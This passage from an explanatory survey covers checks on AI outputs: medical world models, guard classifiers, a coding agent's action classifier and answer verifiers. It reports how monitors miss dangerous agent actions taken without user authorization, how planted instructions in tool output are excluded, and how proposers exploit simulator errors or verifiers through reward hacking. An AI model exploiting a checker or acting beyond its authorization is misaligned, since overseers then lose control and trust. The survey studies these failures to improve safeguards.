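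3. It practised by reinforcement learning on about 3,000 simulated courses of treatment. The software gave a reward of 15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died, with smaller penalties for worsening organ function or rising lactate. Breaking a guideline cost 10.

| | WIS | WPDIS | DR | Followed guidelines | Unsafe doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 7.34 | 18.76 | 7.79 | 78.0% | 2.75% |
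| After stage 1 | 7.17 | 19.56 | 9.21 | 88.0% | 1.09% |
| After stage 2 | 6.81 | 19.61 | 8.99 | 96.9% | 0.51% |
| After stage 3 (SepsisAgent) | 11.14 | 23.40 | 10.01 | 98.0% | 0.22% |

Most of the safety improvement came before the agent practised in the simulator. The first two stages removed about 80% of the unsafe doses by teaching the agent to follow guidelines and to choose doses as doctors do. Practice in the simulator raised the estimated value, which is the less trustworthy measure.

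SepsisAgent slightly outperformed o3 with the world model and guidelines, despite being a much smaller model. It takes about six seconds per decision, which is fast enough for a choice made every four hours.

A more accurate simulator didn't clearly produce a better agent. When Wu and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the forecasts improved on every measure. The agent trained with it had higher WIS and DR scores but a lower WPDIS score. Better forecasts were also only loosely linked to better decisions in the web agents described earlier.

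The final scores come from recorded patients, not the simulator. This is an important safeguard because an agent can learn to exploit a simulator's errors and score well inside it. But the evaluation isn't fully independent, because the test records come from the same hospital as the training records and reflect the same treatment habits. In a further test on 2,862 stays from MIMIC-III, SepsisAgent had the highest WIS and DR scores but not the highest WPDIS. MIMIC-III is an older database from the same hospital, so this test doesn't show how the agent would do at other hospitals.

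The safety metrics are also limited. Training penalized breaches of the guidelines, so good adherence was to be expected. The rules for unsafe doses were not used in training, but they cover only two extremes: leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated, and giving a high vasopressor dose when pressure is already high. Neither rule covers excess fluid, so the 76-year-old could receive very high fluids for two days without adding to the count of unsafe doses.

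Training in the simulator also made the proposer and the checker more alike. After stage 3, SepsisAgent predicted deaths and future need for vasopressors better than the original Qwen model, even without access to the simulator. Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that the agent has learned how patients respond to treatment. It has presumably also learned the simulator's mistakes, which makes it less likely to detect them.

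### Why a useful treatment can look harmful

The most serious of those mistakes could come from the records. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. If the records don't fully capture how sick each patient was, a model may wrongly predict that the treatment raises the risk of death. Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding.

Consider 200 invented patients. The doctors can see who is severely ill, but the database doesn't record it.

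| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Less ill | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All patients | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

The treatment lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in both groups. But a model fitted to the database can learn only from the bottom row, where treated patients die more often. It will predict that treatment raises the risk by 14 points, and a gate that relies on this prediction will block a treatment that saves lives. More records of the same kind won't correct the prediction, because the bottom row will stay the same.

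SepsisAgent's 42 variables capture much of a patient's condition, so the problem should be smaller for it than in this example. But a doctor may still act on things the database leaves out, such as the patient's appearance, a scan or a family's wish to limit treatment.

A language model might correct the error if it has learned the results of randomized trials, but it may not if it learned from the same clinical practice as the checker. Suppose doctors reserve a demanding treatment for patients who seem strong enough to tolerate it, and the records don't mention strength. The treatment will look safer than it is. A proposer trained to imitate doctors may then recommend it to a frail patient whose recorded measurements resemble those of stronger patients, and the world model will predict a good result. SepsisAgent is exposed to this risk because its first two training stages taught it to copy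 doctors' doses from the same database used to train its world model.

### Testing a patient's digital twin

Researchers also build digital twins of patients, much like the twin of the chemical plant. *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a twin exchanges data with its real counterpart so that the two stay synchronized. A model called a digital twin can't necessarily predict the effects of treatment. For example, the digital twin in *RHealthTwin* (Ferdousi and Hossain, 2025) is a language model with structured prompts for wellness advice. Ferdousi and Hossain tested whether its answers resembled reference texts and whether another language model judged them favorably.

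*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise standard for a digital twin meant to check treatments. For each starting condition and each sequence of treatments, the twin's range of outcomes must match the range that real patients would have if they received those treatments. The paper shows that even unlimited treatment records can't prove that a twin meets this standard without a further assumption, such as that doctors based their choices only on recorded information. A randomized trial satisfies this assumption because chance determines who receives the treatment.

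Records can still prove that some twins are wrong. In the example above, 42 of the 100 treated patients died. If the other 100 had also been treated, between 0 and 100 of them would have died. The death rate with everyone treated must therefore be between 21% (42/200) and 71% (142/200), so a twin that predicts 10% is wrong regardless of what the database leaves out.

The range is wide because half the patients went untreated. In a group where 95% of patients received the treatment, the range would be five percentage points wide. Cornish and colleagues extend this calculation to treatments with several steps, and narrow the range by focusing on groups of patients who were likely to receive those treatments.

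Their test can't catch every error. If everyone were treated, the true death rate would be 30%, but the misled model in the example predicts 42%. Both lie between 21% and 71%, so the test would not reject the model.

Cornish and colleagues applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, a whole-body simulator, using records of sepsis patients. According to *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a later study of Pulse, the errors in the simulator's responses to treatment were mainly in salts, metabolism, acidity and the skin. Pulse calculates these responses from physiological equations, so it doesn't learn doctors' habits from records as a learned model does. But Fan and colleagues warn that such equations rest on assumptions that also need testing.

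### What a binding medical check would need

Fan and colleagues describe a rule that could turn such forecasts into a binding check. The software may choose only among treatments that guidelines allow, and at every future step k the forecast must satisfy

Pr(c(sₖ) > c_max) ≤ δ

Here c measures a harm such as toxicity, c_max is the highest acceptable level, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it. With δ at 5%, the gate would release a treatment with a predicted risk of 3% even if the true risk were 12%. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the model's probabilities for the treatments under consideration.

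Those probabilities are least reliable for treatments that few similar patients have received. Fan and colleagues cite CaMeWM, which simulates a treatment only if the records contain enough patients with a similar history who received it. A gate could refer all other cases to a doctor, as the robot filter UNISafe avoids situations that its world model can't predict. This wouldn't remove confounding. The invented database above would pass this check because it contains plenty of treated and untreated patients of both kinds.

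It is still unclear whether such a check helps patients when doctors use it. Fan and colleagues searched four databases in July 2026 and found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. They report that most studies in the field are retrospective, limited to one task, or preclinical, and they describe SepsisAgent's gains as retrospective estimates. Wu and colleagues state that their system is not intended for real clinical decisions.

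Fan and colleagues say a system that plans treatment should have a documented safety case, prospective testing in stages and monitoring after release. A hospital could start by running the checker silently and recording which prescriptions it would have blocked. That would reveal many false rejects without affecting anyone's care. To learn whether the blocks save lives, researchers would need to compare patients treated with and without the check, preferably assigned at random.

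### The Nabla and AMI Labs partnership

Companies have made larger claims for this technology. Nabla, whose software writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, announced an exclusive partnership with Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) on 18 December (Nabla, 2025). The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who has long argued that machines should plan with world models, founded AMI and was an early investor in Nabla. Under the plan, Nabla's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, would become chief executive of AMI and stay at Nabla as chairman and chief AI scientist.

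The agreement gives Nabla first access to AMI's world models. Nabla said this would position it to be the first to offer "FDA-certifiable" AI agents in healthcare. The US Food and Drug Administration clears or approves medical devices, so "certifiable" describes the company's goal, not a status the agency has granted. In March 2026, Groll, Raison and Lebrun (2026) reported AMI's new funding in *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* and repeated the main promises: safe and auditable decisions, simulation of alternative actions, and a credible path to regulatory approval.

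Neither announcement describes a working medical world model or reports a test of one. Groll and colleagues cite research finding that Nabla's existing assistant reduced the time doctors spent on paperwork. That research is about writing notes and doesn't show whether a world model can predict a drug's effects.

Nabla also promises deterministic decisions, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Determinism would have prevented the two conflicting forecasts for SepsisAgent's 76-year-old patient, and would make errors easier to reproduce. But a deterministic model trained on the 200 invented patients would still predict every time that the treatment kills.

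## Guard models: screening text and actions against written rules

The checkers described so far mostly predict what an action will cause. A guard model usually judges only whether a text or an action breaks written rules, which requires no records of what past actions caused. Companies already run guard models on live traffic.

### Rules and a text in, a label out

Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is an early guard model. It receives a numbered list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories the text violates.

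The software can also use the probability of "unsafe" as a score, which the gate compares with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones.

Inan and colleagues trained the model on about 10,500 labelled examples covering six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. In some examples, they deleted the violated category from the list of rules and changed the label to "safe". This trained the model to label a text "safe" whenever it breaks none of the listed rules.

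A developer can put other categories in Llama Guard's prompt, although its training covered only these six. On a test set built around OpenAI's categories, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the prompt also included descriptions and a few examples. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.856. The score combines precision and recall over all thresholds, and 1 is perfect.

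Newer guard models are designed to apply whatever rules they receive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that read a developer's rules at run time and reason about how those rules apply before giving a label. An online shop could write a new rule about fake reviews and start enforcing it the same day, without collecting training examples.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model labelled only 46.3% of texts correctly in an internal test. An answer counted as correct only if the model applied every one of several policies correctly. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. GPT-5 scored 43.2% in its reasoning mode, and OpenAI's internal guard model scored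 52.2%.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about each text also takes a lot of time and computing, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the content that its internal guard model assesses. It sometimes runs that model in the background so that users don't have to wait, but they may then read part of an answer before the model interrupts it. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing in some launches.

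### Training on synthetic examples

Anthropic trained dedicated classifiers without first collecting thousands of real violations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content, called a "constitution". For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry. A language model writes questions and answers for each category, and software paraphrases and translates them to make more. The researchers then train the classifiers on these examples and on ordinary harmless text, which limits false rejects. If the rules change, they can generate new examples and train again.

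The system has one classifier for the user's message and another for the answer. The second produces a new score after each token and stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold. Users can start reading immediately, but the system can't retract text they have already seen.

With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of held-out attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, though Anthropic notes the increase wasn't statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

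Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced this overhead in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their classifiers judge the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless by themselves. This takes more compute, so they added a lightweight first stage and ran the more demanding classifier only when the first stage flagged a problem.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations of the language model being checked:

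p(harmful) = σ(w · activations + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability. Because the language model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The software averages the probe's output over neighbouring tokens so that one unusual word doesn't trigger an alarm.

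Anthropic ran the final system silently on a month of production traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 would get a second check and 50 would be refused. The other 5,450 checks would use some computing time but would not affect users.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Refusals in production |
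|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (final system) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The table shows the refusal rate falling from 0.073% to 0.050%, though both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. This is a fairer comparison than the one Cunningham and colleagues make between the final 0.05% and the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which makes the improvement look very large. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals, for a different version of the classifiers. The main gain is in the additional computing the classifiers need, which Anthropic now puts at about 1%.

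The final system combines the two scores when the probe raises an alarm. This works well partly because the probe and the separate classifier make less similar predictions than two separate classifiers do. Determined adversaries can still defeat guard models, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that no defence is perfectly robust.

### Withholding medical advice until a physician has reviewed it

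A guard model can also enforce a rule about who may give advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AMIE, Google's medical chat system. The paper's version, g-AMIE, interviews patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice, including any diagnosis, test or treatment suggested for that patient.

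Before each reply reaches the patient, a guardrail agent checks it for such advice. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts per turn. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

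The guardrail agent is Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general language model, with a prompt that defines medical advice and gives examples. To test it, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier conversations. They agreed on 80% of the labels, which suggests that the rule is hard to apply. The agent was 95.96% accurate when measured against the combined labels of the two students who agreed most. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers had used these conversations to improve the prompt. It also doesn't distinguish missed advice from false alarms.

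The main study used 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had only a few years of experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

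| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the patient message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

A single rater judged whether each conversation contained advice. The rater found possible advice in six of g-AMIE's 60 conversations and definite advice in none. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed record of their blood pressure. The study didn't include g-AMIE without the guardrail agent, so it doesn't show how much advice the agent removed.

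Following the rule didn't ensure correct diagnoses. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 of the 60 cases, and the guardrail agent wasn't designed to detect such errors. The reviewing physicians were supposed to catch them, but their edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four cases and reduced it in 13. The raters also judged that the physicians had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

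The reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, and they needed about 40% less time than physicians had spent on full consultations by text in an earlier study. The reviewers had not been trained to work this way and couldn't contact the patients. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as a measure of the clinicians' normal ability, because the task was unfamiliar to them and the patients were actors.

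### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests and tended to stop reading them carefully. Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a classifier that runs on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Reading files and editing the project's own files don't need the classifier's approval. Other actions go through a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the same model reasons about the action before judging it again. The default rules cover more than twenty kinds of action, including destroying data, sending it outside the company and disabling security logs. The classifier must also judge whether the user authorized the action.

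The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the output of the agent's tools, which might contain planted instructions. One disadvantage is that if the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

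Anthropic published error rates for both stages.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check prevents 810 of the 850 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first check would have stopped. The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

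In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer, so a false reject usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user, or ends the session if nobody is available.

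Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. To compare it with human review, the company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their review to the classifier would have helped very little.

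The company ran this test on its own product, and the testers weren't working on code they cared about. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed in other ways.

Another test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account to be treated with caution, describes 128 constructed scenarios in which the system failed to block 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%). It also blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions (19.8%). Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of those of the types it is supposed to check. The scenarios varied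 the risk of the task and how many objects an action could affect, so they may have been harder than Anthropic's cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### A dose ten times too high

Suppose a patient should take 2.5 mg of an invented drug once a day, and the maximum for any patient is 10 mg. The proposer misplaces the decimal point and writes, "Please take 25 mg once a day with food, and call your doctor if you feel dizzy." The message is polite and clear, but the dose is dangerous. The table shows how different checkers would handle this message and the same message with the correct dose.

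| Checker | What it compares | 25 mg (wrong) | 2.5 mg (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model with Llama Guard's six categories | The text with rules on violence, weapons and so on | Releases | Releases |
| Guard model with g-AMIE's rule | The text with a ban on individual medical advice | Blocks | Blocks |
| World model of the patient | The predicted effects with safety limits | Blocks if it predicts the harm | Releases if it predicts no harm |
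| Reference table | The dose with the listed maximum | Blocks | Releases |

Each guard model correctly gives both doses the same verdict, because both messages comply with the first set of rules and break the second. A rule like g-AMIE's can keep the dangerous message from the patient, but someone still has to notice that the dose is wrong.

A developer might add a rule against doses above the safe maximum. To apply it, the guard model would need the maximum for every drug, and guard models can be poor sources of facts. OpenAI found that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, without internet access, gave correct answers to 14.2% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and incorrect answers to 82.2%. These questions aren't about doses, but the result is a good reason not to rely on the model to supply the limits. The developer could write the 10 mg limit into the rules,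 but then the guard model would only be comparing two numbers, which ordinary software does more reliably and with less computation.

The world model can use this patient's data and might predict a dangerous fall in blood pressure. But doctors rarely give ten times the normal dose, so the prediction could be badly wrong. How the model represents doses can also hide the dosing error. SepsisAgent's world model, for example, uses five dose levels, so an enormous dose and a much smaller one could both fall into the top level and produce the same forecast.

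The reference table catches this error most reliably, provided the software correctly extracts the drug, number and unit from the message. But it would allow 10 mg for a patient whose failing kidneys can tolerate only 2.5 mg, unless the table includes kidney function. It would also allow a normal dose of the wrong drug. A world model might catch that mistake by predicting that the patient won't improve, but a guard model with either set of rules above would treat the wrong drug the same as the right one.

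## Answer verifiers: scoring, rejecting and trying again

An answer verifier, unlike a guard model, judges whether an answer is correct. Researchers mostly test answer verifiers on mathematics, science and programming questions, where they can compare each verdict with a known solution.

### From a single score to written reasoning

In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to score solutions to school mathematics problems. The proposer wrote many solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one with the highest score. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this method best-of-N, where N is the number of candidates.

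The method is attractive because a model that usually fails at a task may still succeed once in many attempts. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a perfect checker could score 98.9% on Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line tasks, by choosing among the attempts of all the systems on the leaderboard. Real selection methods fall far short of a perfect checker. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, describes a small Llama model that made thousands of attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. It found the right answer at least once for 98% of them, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

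Cobbe's verifier ranked whole solutions. Hunter Lightman and colleagues later scored each step, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes. Checking partial solutions can save a lot of work. Botta and colleagues give the example of a generator that writes random zeros and ones until it produces a string of zeros. For a string of 20, it would write about 21 million digits on average if the checker looked only at finished strings, but about 40 if a perfect checker rejected each wrong digit immediately.

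Early verifiers output only a score. Many newer ones are language models that write out their reasoning and end with a verdict of correct or incorrect. This often works better because the verifier can use what the language model has learned about solving problems.

### Fifteen verifiers and fifteen proposers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied what makes these written verdicts reliable. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both proposer and verifier. The questions were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions that required reasoning in ordinary language.

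Each model answered every question 64 times. From each set, the researchers picked eight answers, four right and four wrong where possible. The verifiers judged these answers without seeing the solutions.

How often a verifier accepted right answers depended mainly on how hard the question was. Verifiers tend to solve the question themselves and compare the results. On harder questions, their own solution is more often wrong, so they reject right answers that don't match it. In one group of hard questions, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections involved a mistake of this kind.

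When there are only three options, a verifier that compares the proposer's answer with its own can do worse than guessing. If the verifier's answer is wrong, it will reject every right answer and accept a wrong one whenever the proposer chose the same option.

How often a verifier rejected wrong answers depended mainly on which model wrote them. The Qwen2.5-72B verifier rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every proposer had got wrong at least once, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the difference.

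Weak models often make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, adding up wrongly or giving no final answer. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its wrong solution still reads well. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for obvious mistakes in 98,782 wrong answers and found that they were rarer in answers from stronger proposers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found that when an answer to a school mathematics problem was wrong, explanations by some frontier models were less useful for judging it than explanations by smaller models.

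A better proposer can therefore cancel out much of the verifier's benefit. Suppose a weak model gives 300 wrong answers to 1,000 questions and the verifier rejects 68% of them, so 96 get through. A stronger model gives only 120 wrong answers, but the verifier rejects just 17% of those, so about 100 get through. A developer who upgrades the proposer but keeps the old estimate of the verifier's error rate would expect about 38 to get through. Zhou and colleagues measured both rejection rates, but the totals of 300 and 120 are invented.

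A stronger verifier helps only in some cases. On questions of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving the questions were also better at judging answers. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the proposer was strong, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved results only slightly more than using the small Qwen2.5-7B. Two verifiers that reasoned at length before each verdict also missed more errors as the proposers became stronger.

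Verification helped weak and medium proposers most. Without a verifier, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### Newer verifiers

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on proofs that human experts had graded. Each model's score was the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models. Sometimes they repeated the faulty argument and approved it, and sometimes they filled a gap in the proof with their own argument without reporting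 the gap.

The wording of the instructions also mattered a lot. A strict prompt that demanded step-by-step grading made the models reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues got better results by combining 12 verdicts from eight different prompts and accepting a proof only if at least eight verdicts were favourable. One prompt they developed along the way uses the models' habit of filling gaps in proofs to find those gaps, by telling the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

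*VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check agents' work. The programs were too strict, rejecting 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepting only 21% to 70% of valid ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall. On one group of tasks, checks written by GPT-5.6 Sol blocked every attempt to cheat but accepted only 23% of valid solutions.

Verifiers that judge answers directly more often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of published error rates, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. However, the wrong answers in that test contained planted errors, not a proposer's own mistakes.

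Some verifiers accept answers with no content. When researchers submitted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as the answer, Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%.

### Retrying until something passes

When a verifier rejects an answer, many systems ask the proposer to try again. Each retry is also another chance for a wrong answer to pass, as with the purchase check in WebShop.

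Let p be the share of attempts that are right, t the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. The chance that one attempt passes is

s = t × p + f × (1 − p)

If the attempts are independent and the system releases the first answer that passes, then with up to N attempts

P(right answer released) = (t × p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

P(wrong answer released) = (f × (1 − p) / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

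Iyengar derives the first of these formulas, and the other can be derived the same way. Suppose a verifier with the error rates used earlier, 20% false accepts and 5% false rejects, receives 1,000 requests.

| | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of attempts wrong, one attempt | 665 | 60 | 275 |
| Up to four attempts | 912 | 82 | 6 |
| Unlimited attempts | 917 | 83 | 0 |
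| 95% of attempts wrong, one attempt | 48 | 190 | 762 |
| Up to four attempts | 132 | 530 | 338 |
| Unlimited attempts | 200 | 800 | 0 |

Retrying works well on the easier questions, where it turns 275 missing answers into 252 right ones and 23 wrong ones. On the hard questions, it adds about four wrong answers for every right one. A limit on retries and a good fallback therefore matter most on hard questions. With only one attempt, the system sends 762 of the 1,000 hard requests to the fallback and releases 190 wrong answers, compared with 800 when it retries.

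Limiting the number of attempts doesn't make the released answers more reliable, though. In this example, 80% of the released answers to hard questions are wrong whether the model gets one attempt or unlimited attempts. If a developer can recognize hard questions in advance, it may be better to send them straight to a person.

If a verifier had the higher error rates cited in *Checking the Checkers* (33.6% and 16.2%), a system with unlimited retries would release about 147 wrong answers per 1,000 easier requests and 884 per 1,000 hard ones.

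Most systems receive both easier and hard requests. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 requests are easier and 100 are hard. About 11% of the answers released on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 25% of those released on later attempts. The error rate rises because the easier questions pass early and leave a larger share of hard ones for later attempts, not because the verifier gets worse. Repeated rejection is therefore a reason to distrust the answer that finally passes.

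Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this in programming. They had language models write short programs until one passed a small set of tests, then used a much larger set to find out which of the passing programs were wrong. A correct program earned one point. When they deducted four points for a wrong one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even if computing was free. If the deduction is large enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

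Unlimited attempts also can't always make up for a weak proposer. If 85% of the weak model's programs that pass the verifier are correct, and a strong model gets 90% right on the first attempt, the weak model will never match the strong one by retrying.

Iyengar found that wrong programs by stronger models pass fixed tests more often, from 1.5% of the time for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass are more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote them. Both can be true because weak models write many more wrong programs. Suppose a weak model writes 900 wrong programs out of 1,000 and 5% of the wrong ones pass. Then 45 wrong programs pass along with 100 correct ones, so 31% of the passing programs are wrong. If a strong model writes 100 wrong programs out of 1,000 and 30% of those pass, then 30 wrong programs pass along with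 900 correct ones, so about 3% of the passing programs are wrong.

The assumption that attempts are independent can fail too. Iyengar reports that a small Llama model solved an average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems. Attempts also stop being independent when the system sends back the reasons for a rejection, as the web agent WAC does.

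If no retry is possible, a strict verifier can do more harm than good. Iyengar describes a programming agent that fixed 32.5% of the software issues in a benchmark with one attempt each. When a verifier had to approve each fix, the agent fixed only 25.1%, because the verifier blocked some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. This benchmark, like WebShop, counts both a wrong answer and no answer as failures, so blocking a wrong fix does not raise the score. The strict verifier might still be worthwhile if a wrong fix would damage a working product.

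### Why the highest score can mislead

The top-scoring candidate in best-of-N is likely to be one that the verifier has overrated, the same bias that arises when a world model ranks actions. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

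Generating more candidates makes this worse. Suppose that 0.2% of a proposer's answers are wrong but have a feature, such as a particular layout, that earns the verifier's highest possible score. The chance of getting at least one such answer is 2% with ten candidates and 64% with 512, and the verifier picks one whenever it is present. If the verifier accepts most answers, a system that releases the first answer the verifier accepts would release one of these less than 1% of the time.

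Optimizing against a learned score can make the true results worse, according to Stroebl and colleagues' summary of a 2022 study by Leo Gao and colleagues. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this effect on three sets of reasoning problems. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a scoring model picked one.

| Problems | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | With a penalty for unusual answers, N = 512 |
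|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

The penalty in the last column works much like the disagreement signal in the robot filter UNISafe. Yu, Wu and Block trained a second network to reproduce the scoring model's internal state on ordinary answers to GSM8K problems. The network reproduces it poorly when an answer is unlike those it has seen, so its error shows how unusual the answer is. The software then computes

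adjusted score = score − λ × error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the two sets that the network hadn't trained on, choosing the least unusual answer and ignoring the score altogether worked better still, at 11.9% and 22.1%. The scoring model was evidently a poor guide there. A stronger one might not fail so badly, and a penalty like this could also count against a correct answer that takes an original approach.

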